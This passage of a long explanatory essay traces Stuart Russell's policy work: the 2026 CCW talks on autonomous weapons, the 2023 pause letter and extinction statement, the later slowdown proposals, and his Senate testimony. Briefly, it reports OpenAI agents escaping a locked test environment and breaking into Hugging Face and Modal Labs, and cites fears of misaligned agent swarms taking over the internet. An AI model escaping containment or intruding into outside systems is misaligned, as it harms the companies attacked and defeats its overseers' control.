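Over 70 states had called the draft elements a basis for negotiation, up from 42 a year earlier, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). But the Red Cross noted that the group had mostly restated general principles, and it still wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose behaviour users cannot predict. The ban on unpredictable weapons had broad support but did not make it into the final text. The elements also leave out the ban on targeting people, which matters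 most to Russell's argument because it would cover the small drones he warns about.

### The Seventh Review Conference

The CCW holds a review conference every five years, and supporters aimed for the one that opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. The Secretary-General and the Red Cross had called in 2023 for a treaty by 2026. ThePrint reported that by March 2026 the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, had conceded that states would realistically miss the deadline. Supporters could still hope for a mandate to negotiate a treaty, but no more than that.

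Governments arrived with different plans. In a working paper of 4 November, the United States argued for a non-binding document, which states could update as technology changed and apply without waiting for ratification. The United States also said that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a protocol drafted within a year, and argued that states should settle the remaining disputes by negotiating rather than by repeating the discussion. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador chosen to chair the relevant committee, offered a compromise that allowed two years.

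| | What the group would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Seven states | A protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | A protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Adopted | An instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

Russia's position is known mostly from what its diplomats rejected. It preferred open-ended discussions and voluntary guidelines, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). On the conference's opening day, Russia blocked the agenda in a dispute over whether observers, such as the European Union, could speak (Arete News, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026). The conference never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure.

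Support for a binding agreement was nevertheless wide. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*), and a clear majority had backed Schialer's plan.

The fullest account of what followed is by Magnus Løvold, who writes for a newsletter published by Lex International and plainly favours a treaty. The meetings were closed, so parts of it rest on what delegates told him. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), he describes how the text shrank:

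- By Thursday evening, all the operative parts of Schialer's plan were in square brackets, the mark of disputed wording. Some delegations wanted "consider and formulate" in place of "negotiate".
- On Friday afternoon a new draft proposed a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain.
- During the night, supporters gave up the protocol. They accepted an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", and then one that merely contained binding and non-binding elements.
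- At about 2:00 on Saturday, the draft told the group to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
- By 3:30, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. Its head of delegation is said to have had no instructions from Moscow allowing any negotiations. The second objection is strange, since the treaty's full name is the Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons.

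Most headlines were about the dropped verb, but supporters had already given up more than that. Even the 2:00 draft did not promise a binding treaty. It would have committed states to negotiate bans and limits, and left their legal force to be decided later.

News reports disagree about who was to blame. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) names Russia, while the Swiss report quoted in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) lists the United States among the opponents. Both can be right, because Russia made the final objections and the United States had opposed a binding mandate from the start. The United States therefore got much of what it wanted without having to object last.

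The expert group will now meet for ten days a year, beginning on 1 March 2027, and report in 2028. It will recommend, again by consensus, whether the members should adopt the result as a binding protocol. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided, called the agreement a significant step forward. The Red Cross called it a missed opportunity, and Tegmark, for the Future of Life Institute, called it "an empty agreement".

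The ministry has a point, though a small one. The group was to elaborate "measures" in 2021 and "elements of an instrument" in 2023, and now it is to write the instrument itself. But each change in its task takes two or three years, and armies are changing much faster than the text. Løvold mentions reports that autonomous weapons have already killed civilians in Ukraine.

Supporters could also use Article 8 of the convention, which lets any member propose a protocol and requires the UN to call a conference if a majority agrees. A majority is 65 states, and 66 members had already called the draft elements a basis for negotiation, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026). However, Article 8 also says that such a conference adopts protocols "in the same manner" as the convention, which states adopted by consensus, so a single state might still be able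 to block a protocol. States could avoid this by negotiating outside the convention, as they did for the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions.

### The case against a ban

Opponents argue first that existing law already covers these weapons. The United States told the UN in 2024 that humanitarian law applies to the use of any weapon system. An army that cannot tell soldiers from civilians with an autonomous weapon may not use it, whatever a new protocol says. This is true, but humanitarian law also applied to blinding lasers, and states banned those anyway because a specific rule leaves less to argue about. The Red Cross adds in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that users of autonomous weapons will often not know who or what they will hit, or when and where. A commander with so little information can hardly make the judgements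 that existing law requires. Russell worries more about accurate weapons in the wrong hands. Massacres are already illegal, so he needs a treaty to control who can get the weapons.

The military argument for autonomous weapons is stronger than it was in 2015. The United States maintains that autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians if it is used properly, although Egypt and Sierra Leone questioned a similar claim in 2017. Jamming in Ukraine has also given armies a reason to want autonomy. According to Breaking Defense (2023), American officials feared that a treaty would deny useful and even life-saving technology to the countries that obeyed it. Japan made a similar argument in 2024, saying that effective rules need the participation of every country with advanced technology. Its neighbours China, Russia and North Korea all declined to support the 2026 resolution.

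Campaigners reply that willing states should go ahead anyway, because a rule that most countries accept puts pressure on the rest. The landmine treaty partly supports this argument, since casualties fell after it even though the United States, Russia and China never joined. But several European countries have recently left that treaty because of the threat from Russia, which suggests such rules are weakest when a state feels in danger.

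The absence of the big powers is an especially serious problem for Russell's purposes. His model for controlling drone factories is the chemical weapons treaty, which works because the countries with large chemical industries belong to it. A drone treaty without the United States, Russia, China or Israel might well restrain how its members fight, but it would not cover many of the factories.

Verification is difficult because, as Russell told the Lords, a software update can turn a piloted drone into an autonomous one. Two experts told the 2017 meeting that states could check a ban with the help of industry, as they do for chemical weapons. This might work against huge stockpiles, since inspectors can count drones and visit factories, but it would not reveal how an army had used a few hundred drones. Campaigners can fairly answer that the blinding-laser protocol has largely held without inspectors,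 although armies had far less use for blinding lasers than they have for autonomy.

Opponents also used to say it was too soon to negotiate because nobody could define the weapons. In 2023 the State Department still said it was "not the right time", citing basic disagreements among states. That objection became much weaker in September 2026, when all the members, including Russia and the United States, accepted a description of the weapons under discussion.

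### Who deserves the credit

Human Rights Watch was already campaigning on autonomous weapons when CCW members took up the subject in 2013, two years before the open letter. Scientists did not put it on the UN's agenda, and states did most of the diplomatic work that followed. The Future of Life Institute's guide for diplomats lists a Caribbean declaration in 2023 and conferences in the Philippines, Sierra Leone and Austria over the following months. The seven-state proposal and the General Assembly resolutions also came from governments.

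The legal content comes more from the Red Cross than from Russell. The September elements reflect his argument about scale at most slightly, in the request to limit the size of an operation. They include nothing on how many weapons a factory may make or a state may own.

The researchers gave the campaign credibility. When governments dismissed the weapons as science fiction, thousands of people who built AI systems could contradict them. In 2017 a DeepMind representative told the expert group that the company supported a ban, which no human rights organisation could have said on its behalf. The researchers' credibility probably helped persuade undecided governments, but nobody has measured by how much, and the war in Ukraine must have persuaded some too.

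Support has grown. Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favour of a binding agreement, compared with 22 that wanted a ban in 2017, though the comparison overstates the growth because a government can back regulation without backing a ban. The strongest opponents have changed their positions much less. Israel, Russia and the United States spoke against a ban at that first meeting in 2017, and all three voted no in October 2026.

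## The 2023 pause letter and extinction statement

In the spring of 2023, Russell signed two public texts about advanced AI. The pause letter, published in March, asked AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. The extinction statement, published in May, said only that the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority. The heads of the leading AI companies signed the statement but not the letter.

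### A pause with a threshold

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories called on every laboratory to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and governments were to impose one if companies did not agree to it quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety rules strict enough to make systems that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories also wanted new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, liability for harm and public money for safety research.

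Staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote the letter after consulting experts including Russell and Bengio, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Russell told CNN (2023) that he "wasn't involved in writing" it. Both accounts can be true if he gave advice and others wrote the text. He was still more involved with the letter than most signatories, who first heard of it when the institute asked them to sign.

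Nobody defined "more powerful than GPT-4". The institute later suggested measuring training computation, which would have given inspectors a number to check, although OpenAI had not published the figure for GPT-4. A limit on computation also weakens as training methods improve. Suppose researchers need only a third as much computation each year to get the same result. After six months, a training run at the limit would match one that originally needed 1.7 times as much computation, which is tolerable. After three years the factor would be 27, so a long moratorium would have to keep lowering its limit.

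The letter set a minimum length for the pause but no criteria for ending it. The institute conceded that the new laws and agencies would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months".

More than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed the pause letter in March, according to Goudarzi (2023), and the count has since reached 31,810. The early list included some false names because people shared the letter online before the institute was ready and others maliciously added signatures. Musk, Bengio and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak did sign. Communications of the ACM noted that Altman, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google did not.

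The computer scientist Aaronson remarked in *If AI scaling is to be shut down* that many of the signatories probably agreed with each other about little else. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, for instance, both signed, although in 2019 they had mocked the fear of a robot takeover. The long list therefore shows that many people were uneasy about the pace of development, but not that they broadly agreed with Russell about where it was leading.

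### A priority without a demand

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* is a single 22-word sentence. Its signatories say that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale ...". The center, a San Francisco non-profit, wanted to help experts voice such worries and see how many colleagues shared them.

More than 350 people had signed the extinction statement when the Center for AI Safety published it on 30 May 2023. They included Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Norvig. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), staff checked each signature by email or personal contact, and nobody from Meta's leadership had signed. LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist at the time.

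The organisers kept the extinction statement short so that as many people as possible could accept it, according to a news report that Techyes reproduces. It gives no probability, date or remedy, so people could sign it whether they put the risk at one in a thousand or one in two. A chief executive could sign it and still approve a larger training run without contradicting the text. To sign the pause letter, the same executive would have had to promise to stop work while competitors might carry on.

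Amodei's later comments show that a person could sincerely sign the extinction statement without supporting a pause. In 2026 he wrote that he had thought a pause "made little sense" in 2023, the year he signed the statement.

The center described the signatories as "establishing" extinction from AI as one of the world's most important problems. Their signatures can show that the worry is not confined to outsiders, which was the center's stated purpose, but they can't establish how important the problem is. The statement mentions only extinction, while Russell also worries about a permanent loss of human control even if everyone survives. Signing it did not contradict his remark to Pinker in 2020 that he did not find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity, because an unlikely catastrophe can still deserve priority.

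### Why Russell signed

Russell thought many people had misread the letter as a call to ban AI research. A few weeks after it came out, he said in an interview for the World Economic Forum's *Radio Davos* that companies had built a powerful technology before anyone had written rules for it. Governments move slowly, so he wanted a pause on more powerful models to give regulators time to catch up.

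Russell doubted that current language models could plan far ahead, and he was "not too concerned" that GPT-4 would go rogue. He was more worried about misuse. For example, someone could have GPT-4 read a person's social media posts and write an article designed to weaken that person's support for Ukraine, then do the same for a million others within hours. The letter's threshold fits this view fairly well, since it left GPT-4 in use and applied only to its successors.

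His main reason was that nobody understood how the models worked. He asked CNN's readers to picture a chain-link fence covering 500 square miles, with about a trillion adjustable links. Engineers adjust the links until the network predicts the next word well, "and then you hope for the best". He said that publishing every setting would not help, because the companies could not interpret them either. He concluded that there was no way to show that large language models and their descendants were safe.

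Developers had a method for improving their models' behaviour, reinforcement learning from human ratings, which Russell compared to telling a dog "Good dog!" or "Bad dog!". He said on *Radio Davos* that OpenAI had proudly announced that its new model misbehaved 29% less often than the previous one. If the older model misbehaved once in a thousand conversations, the new one would still misbehave in 71,000 out of a hundred million.

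Russell wanted developers to prove that their systems were safe before release, rather than leave the public to prove harm afterwards. Nobody would accept a nuclear plant operator's excuse that it was pretty difficult to stop the plant exploding. People board aeroplanes because strict rules govern their design, and he expected most countries to set up agencies for AI like those that oversee aviation. He wrote in The Guardian on 2 April that governments must step in if technology companies refused to see the risks, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *AI has much to offer humanity* (2023). That July he argued for regulation before the Senate.

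These reasons support a much longer pause than the letter requested. If nobody knows how to show that a language model is safe, six months of writing rules will probably not change that. A strict duty to prove safety would then amount to a ban on more powerful language models until somebody finds a way. Russell seemed willing to accept this. He said that companies that could not make a system follow the rules should not release it, "and it's as simple as that".

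### "A new wave of obscurantism"

Ng and LeCun answered the letter in an online conversation that April, which the forum post *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)* reproduces. LeCun said the proposal smacked of "a new wave of obscurantism". He compared it to the Ottoman Empire's resistance to the printing press, which he blamed for turning the region into an intellectual backwater. Ng emphasised that people would lose the improvements a model better than GPT-4 would bring to education, health care and much else.

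LeCun wanted governments to regulate products but not research and development. He also called OpenAI's work on GPT-4 product development, not research, so by his own rule a government could regulate at least its release. His real disagreement with Russell was about training. A model that nobody outside the company can use looks harmless, and LeCun would not regulate it until a small trial revealed real harm. But in July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a locked testing environment and broke into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The harm came from a test, before any customer was involved, so a rule limited to products would not have covered it.

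Ng had called AI escaping implausible for decades or even centuries. He meant an AI that outsmarts billions of people, and these agents did far less than that. He also thought governments could simply order companies to shut down their servers, and the 2026 incidents do not show otherwise.

Both men thought safety work on superhuman AI was premature. LeCun asked how anyone could design seatbelts for a car that did not exist. In 2026 Amodei made a similar argument about the models of 2023, which he thought were too weak to deceive or manipulate people in any significant way. Trying to solve alignment with them, he wrote, was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Engineers might well have learned little from six extra months, but Russell mainly wanted the time for governments, which could create a regulator without waiting for a more dangerous model.

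Supporters of the pause often cited the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on limits for experiments with recombinant DNA. Ng thought those limits made sense because germs can escape and can't be shut off. Russell drew a different lesson from Paul Berg, one of the organisers, who wrote in 2008 that once commercial interests dominate the conversation about a new technology, it is too late to regulate it. By that standard, the pause letter was probably already late, because tens of billions of dollars were going into AI.

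### Whether anyone could enforce a pause

Ng also said the proposal was not "implementable", because laboratories and countries were competing. The Future of Life Institute believed the companies would like a pause, and that a public commitment from all of them would relieve the pressure to continue. An example with invented scores, where higher is better, shows why such a commitment might not hold.

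| | Lab B pauses | Lab B trains |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A pauses | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| Lab A trains | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Both laboratories prefer a joint pause to a race, as the institute supposed, but each gains a point by training, whatever the other does. Suppose that inspectors have a probability *q* of catching a laboratory that breaks the pause, and that they fine it *F* points. Pausing is then the better choice only if *q* × *F* is greater than 1, so if inspectors catch half of the offenders, the fine has to exceed 2 points.

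Ng was right that the signatories had asked for a verifiable pause without explaining who would verify it or what would happen to a laboratory that cheated. But his conclusion does not follow, because a government could inspect laboratories and fine those that cheated. He rejected a legislated pause on other grounds, calling it "terrible innovation policy".

Critics often mentioned China because a government can only inspect companies in its own country. The institute answered that six months was too short for anyone to catch up. Russell replied on *Radio Davos* that China had just proposed stricter rules than the United States was ever likely to adopt. Among other things, the draft rules required AI systems to output true information. Language models could not guarantee this, so some people read the draft as a ban. The final rules, published that July, were softer, and Chinese companies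 soon released chatbots to the public.

### Present harms, hype and the companies' interests

The letter's first footnote cites "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models. Its listed authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, objected within days. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but found them "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype", according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. They argued that harm comes from the people and corporations that deploy automated systems, so regulators should focus on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices, according to DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*.

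Margaret Mitchell, then at Hugging Face, told Reuters that the letter promoted priorities that benefit the institute's supporters, and that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have". *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, the resulting Reuters article, noted that the Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute.

The institute replied that it also cared about discrimination, misinformation and lost jobs, and had supported European legislation against such harms. The letter does not mention discrimination. It does mention propaganda and automation, but AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* argued that neither was a risk in the way the letter implied. A pause on future models would also not have affected harmful systems already in use. The critics had less reason to object to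 the letter's proposals for auditing and liability, which could cover existing systems too.

"Stochastic parrot" describes a system that repeats patterns in text without understanding them. Russell told CNN that language models were more than that, but he could not say where they fell between a human being and a piece of paper with intelligent writing on it. He had been mostly sceptical that they would lead to real intelligence. The charge of hype is much weaker now than it was then. In 2023 it was reasonable to doubt that language models would soon compete with skilled people, but by 2026 companies were using these models to help build the next generation of AI.

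The extinction statement drew a sharper version of this criticism because company heads had signed it. An essay in Scientific American listed wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography as the real dangers, and linked talk of the end of the world to AI firms' hype. The statement could serve a company by making its product sound extraordinarily powerful, and signing it requires nothing of the company. It may also encourage rules that large companies can afford and small ones can't, as Ng suspects.

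None of this shows that the sentence is false or explains why professors such as Russell, who had no AI model to sell, signed it. But the critics were right that the public could learn very little from a chief executive's signature, because signing committed the executive to nothing. A commitment to delay a product would have been much better evidence of concern.

Some people took both sets of worries seriously. VentureBeat reported on another statement about AI harms, whose signatories included Gebru and Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser. Nelson also quoted a working group's view that present harms and uncertain future hazards both deserve urgent attention. Researchers have since used surveys to test whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms.

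### What happened next

No pause took place. When asked on *Radio Davos* in 2023 whether one had, Russell said it was "up for debate", citing the Chinese draft rules and Altman's assurance that OpenAI was not training GPT-5. The assurance was temporary, and OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025.

Governments did begin to act, in an order that makes it tempting to credit the two texts:

- In April 2023, Britain announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI models.
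- On 13 May, Freeman (2023), in *AI pioneer warns UK is failing to protect against 'existential threat'*, reported Russell's complaint that the British government was not doing enough.
- On 24 May, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei.
- On 30 May, the extinction statement appeared.
- On 7 June, Sunak announced an international summit on AI safety.

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI. Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute, a public body that tests advanced models, and several other countries followed.

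Governments seldom plan an international summit in eight days, and Sunak had met three of the most important signatories before the statement came out. ChatGPT probably caused much of this activity by itself, since it alarmed both the people who wrote the letters and the ministers who read them. The Future of Life Institute offers more direct evidence of influence, reporting that UNESCO used the pause letter to urge its member states to apply its AI ethics principles faster. But the institute is hardly neutral about its own letter, and the principles predated the letter.

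The safety institutes also did much less than the pause letter's signatories wanted. They tested models largely by agreement with the companies and could not stop a release. In 2025 the British and American institutes dropped the word "safety" from their names.

### The two calls of autumn 2025

Russell signed two further texts in the autumn of 2025, both more specific than the extinction statement. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the United Nations in September, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do, such as copying itself without permission, or that people must never do with it. CHAI campaigned in its own name here, helping to organise the call with the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society. By early December 2026 governments had not announced an agreement.

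The Future of Life Institute organised the other text, the Statement on Superintelligence. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". When the Center for AI Safety's newsletter described the statement, more than 50,000 people had signed, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and politicians from the left and the right. The count has since passed 134,000.

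The pause letter set a minimum length but no condition for ending, while the prohibition in the 2025 statement has conditions for ending but no date, and could last forever if scientists never agree. Russell said it was not a ban in the usual sense but a demand for adequate safety measures. This is consistent with what he told CNN about AI in 2023, when he said the goal was "not to stop it from becoming more intelligent than humans" but to keep it controllable as it became more powerful. The word "prohibition" is still considerably stronger than anything he had signed about AI in general before.

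### The companies ask for a slowdown

In 2026 the demand for a slower pace came from employees of leading AI companies. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement published on 28 July, has 1,386 of their signatures, according to its website. They believe that AI may soon automate AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people can understand or control them. The signatories include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and two researchers who worked with Russell at Berkeley on the off-switch game and recommender systems, Anca Dragan (now at Google) and Micah Carroll (now at OpenAI).

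The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, which they might need later, but they did not ask anyone to slow down. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) emphasises this condition. The request is modest, but it concerns what the pause letter left out. The employees write that no company or country wants to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the technical and legal means to slow everyone at once.

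Altman's position had also changed. According to Axios, he said the Hugging Face break-in was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. The pause was for safety reasons, but it came only after an accident and without any agreement with competitors.

On 12 September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and called for an actual slowdown. He proposed independent evaluators inside each company, then common limits among companies in democratic countries, then an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. He committed Anthropic to the first step immediately. He said he had changed his mind since 2023 because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the Hugging Face incident had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He feared that such a swarm could take over the entire internet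 within six to twelve months. Altman and Musk responded favourably, and *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reported that the call was gaining support.

Amodei said that pacing "does not mean halting model training". His more detailed plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), appeared on 30 November. He wants a law requiring a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before anyone uses a much more capable model to improve future models. He still calls a general pause infeasible and undesirable. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that OpenAI now has its own pacing proposal.

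| | What it asks for | What triggers it | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 2023 | A halt to training | Anything more powerful than GPT-4 | After at least six months |
| Extinction statement, 2023 | A global priority | Nothing specified | Nothing specified |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | A prohibition on development | Superintelligence | When scientists agree and the public consents |
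| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Tools for a future slowdown | Automated AI development | Nothing specified |
| Amodei's plan, November 2026 | A wait before a model helps build others | Significantly greater capabilities | After 60 to 90 days, unless an agency extends it |

Like the pause letter, the November 2026 plan has a trigger and a time limit, but the head of a leading company wrote it. It would restrict that company much less than the letter's pause would have, because training can continue during the wait.

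*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates how much time such measures would gain. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. In the group's model, a wait of 60 to 90 days delays the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic has also said it will try a 14-day wait and delay one large training run by six weeks. The 14-day wait would gain about two weeks if companies kept to it throughout, but the six-week delay would gain only two or three days because research would continue in the meantime.

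That last estimate is a problem for the 2023 letter, which also proposed stopping large training runs while letting other research continue. At the same ratio, a six-month pause would have delayed dangerous capabilities by only 9 to 13 days. The ratio was probably higher in 2023, when AI did little of the research and progress depended more on larger training runs, but the delay might still have been much shorter than six months. Lifland wants a pause on AI research itself, as soon as possible, followed by negotiations with China.

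The 2026 proposals also face doubts about who would be in charge. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. One expert told CNA, for *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026), that an agreement between countries could be more difficult to negotiate than the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War.

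Under the compulsory certification that Russell prefers, a model would stay off the market until its developer had shown that it was safe, however long that took.

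## Testimony to the US Senate and in court

On 25 July 2023, Russell testified to a US Senate subcommittee alongside Bengio and Amodei. He proposed rules ranging from labels on machine-made content to safety checks in computer chips. Congress has passed none of the main proposals, but the European Union and a few American states have adopted milder versions of several. In May 2026, Russell testified in a California court as a paid expert for Musk, who was suing OpenAI.

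### Systems that nobody understands

Russell's written testimony began by explaining why he thinks language models are hard to regulate. For most of AI's history, engineers built systems from parts they understood and could usually predict whether a change would be an improvement. Engineers now train a network by making quintillions of small adjustments to billions of numbers, and Russell described the result as a black box.

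Russell attributed ChatGPT's fluency to the amount of preceding text it used to predict each word. A program that uses only the previous word produces text that hardly looks like English. One that uses the previous three produces fairly grammatical sentences that wander off the subject. ChatGPT used about 3,000 words and could produce long, coherent arguments. Russell still doubted that its answers came from any consistent picture of the world, since it had answered that an elephant is bigger than a cat and then that neither is bigger.

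Apparently superhuman systems can also fail in ways that no expert would. Russell's research group found that an average player could use an unusual but legal style of play to beat Go programs rated more than 1,000 points above the best human player. This is probably the most useful experiment in the testimony for a regulator, because a company could have tested those programs on thousands of normal games without finding the fault.

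### The harms he listed

Besides extinction, Russell listed the risks of bias, disinformation, lost jobs and manipulation by recommender systems. He also gave examples of chatbots inventing facts. Two lawyers had paid a fine for citing court cases that ChatGPT made up, and ChatGPT had falsely accused an American law professor of sexual harassment and an Australian mayor of bribery.

His examples of biological and chemical risk were more alarming but harder to interpret. Researchers had used a drug-discovery program to search for poisons, and in less than six hours it proposed 40,000 toxic molecules. In an exercise at MIT, students spent an hour with chatbots, which suggested four viruses that might cause a pandemic and outlined how to make them. The exercise showed that chatbots could gather dangerous information for people without training, but not that the students could have made a virus.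 Amodei, who was more careful on this point, told the senators that current tools filled in some missing steps of weapons production "incompletely and unreliably", and that tools two or three years later might fill in all of them.

On loss of control, Russell quoted Alan Turing's 1951 prediction that machines would take over at some stage. He argued, as he had in 2014, that a machine doesn't need a body to do harm, since it can already send email, buy things online and hire people.

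### What he asked for

Russell started from the rule he had defended that spring, that developers must show a system is safe before they release it. He conceded that nobody knew how to write a criterion that would stop only the systems that threaten humanity, so he proposed starting with simpler requirements.

Russell wanted governments to license developers and to register their hardware, their software and possibly their largest training runs. Companies would have to label machine-made content and give researchers access to any system that could manipulate large numbers of citizens. People would have an absolute right to know whether they were dealing with a person or a machine. He also wanted to ban algorithms that can decide to kill, including civilian ones such as an armed door camera. In a footnote he suggested keeping AI out of the decision to launch nuclear weapons, and he thought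 the United States and China might agree to this. Their presidents did agree in November 2024, though only in a statement.

The most important proposal was to remove from the market any system that crossed a red line, such as copying itself, breaking into other computers, helping terrorists make biological weapons or defaming real people. Developers would also have to build in a way to shut down a system and all its copies, and use it if the system began to replicate.

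Russell expected this rule to make companies fund safety research. He told the senators that investors were putting roughly $10 billion a month into companies pursuing AGI, which no government agency could match. But a company might go out of business if its product had to stay off the market until it could show that the fault would never recur, so it would have a strong reason to spend its own money on understanding its systems.

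The incentive is real, but the red lines cover very different dangers. A system that copies itself to another computer might be the start of losing control, while one that falsely reports a bribery conviction causes a kind of harm that courts already handle. Chatbots in 2023 made false statements about people fairly often, so a strict rule on defamation would have forced them all off the market. The courts have been much more lenient. An American radio host whose lawsuit Russell cited lost to OpenAI in 2025, partly because the journalist who received ChatGPT's false claim had not believed it.

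Russell also wanted a federal agency with the power to write rules, arguing that Congress could not pass laws fast enough. As evidence, he cited the EU, which had to add a section on language models to its AI Act halfway through drafting. He proposed an international body to coordinate the national agencies, perhaps along the lines of those for nuclear energy, civil aviation or shipping. He also wanted governments to fund far more research on AI that is safe by design, such as systems that learn human preferences or that reason only in ways mathematicians can prove sound.

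Russell's last proposal was aimed at criminals and hostile states, who would ignore all the others. Ordinary computers run any program that hasn't been identified as malicious. He wanted them to run only programs they could establish were safe. At first, a computer might check for a digital signature from an authorised producer. Later, each program would come with a mathematical proof of its safety, a technique called proof-carrying code.

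The technique works because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. It takes a while to discover which two numbers multiply to give 8,051, but only a moment to confirm that 83 and 97 do. However, a chip can check only a property that somebody has stated exactly. It can check that a program never writes outside its own part of memory, but "never helps anyone make a weapon" is too vague to check. A signature is easier to check than a proof, but it shows only who made the program.

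### Three witnesses and four senators

*Oversight of A.I* (2024), the Senate Judiciary Committee's record of the hearing, shows that the senators were often more interested in other matters. Josh Hawley asked who owned the technology, pressed Amodei about Google's investment in Anthropic, and objected that workers in Kenya had earned $1.46 to $3.74 an hour screening disturbing text for ChatGPT. Amy Klobuchar asked about fake videos of politicians and telephone scams. Marsha Blackburn worried about musicians. Russell answered "No" when she asked him whether the industry was mature enough to regulate itself.

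Russell suggested putting a big red frame around any machine-generated image to help people recognize fake videos. For text, he described a proposal to store every model's output in encrypted form, so that a platform could check whether a machine had written something without exposing private conversations. He said he did not want a Ministry of Truth. When Senator Klobuchar asked why researchers needed a legal right to data, he told her that his group had negotiated with a large platform for three years before the company withdrew at the end.

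Chairman Richard Blumenthal brought the discussion back to creating a new regulator. All three witnesses nodded when he asked whether companies should have to report serious failures. They all supported strict oversight but relied on different safeguards.

Amodei wanted tests before release, including tests by outsiders and national security experts. He warned that the science of testing was at an early stage and that without better measurements any regulation would be a rubber stamp. He accepted recalls as a backup in case the tests were wrong. Russell preferred mathematical guarantees to tests. He pointed to nuclear power, where designers once had to show that a major accident would happen at most once in 10,000 years and now have to show at most once in 10 million. Such figures depend on a scientific understanding of reactors, and he thought work on a similar understanding of AI had barely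 begun.

Bengio expected some dangerous systems to appear whatever the rules were. He guessed, without giving a calculation, that good regulation might make a rogue AI a hundred times less likely. He still wanted non-profit laboratories to prepare defences against one, and he wanted them in several democracies in case one of those countries stopped being democratic.

They also disagreed about whether the United States would need a new AI agency. Russell said it undoubtedly would, because AI might eventually produce most of the country's economic output. Bengio agreed, partly because a single body could represent the country in dealings with others. Amodei didn't mind whether Congress created a new agency or gave more power to existing ones, as long as it acted fast. This fit his expectation of serious biological risks by 2025 or 2026, since a new agency can take years to set up.

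### The burden of proof

Russell gave the Senate a second written statement in December 2023, for a forum on "doomsday scenarios". It was shorter than the first and argued mainly that developers should bear the burden of proof.

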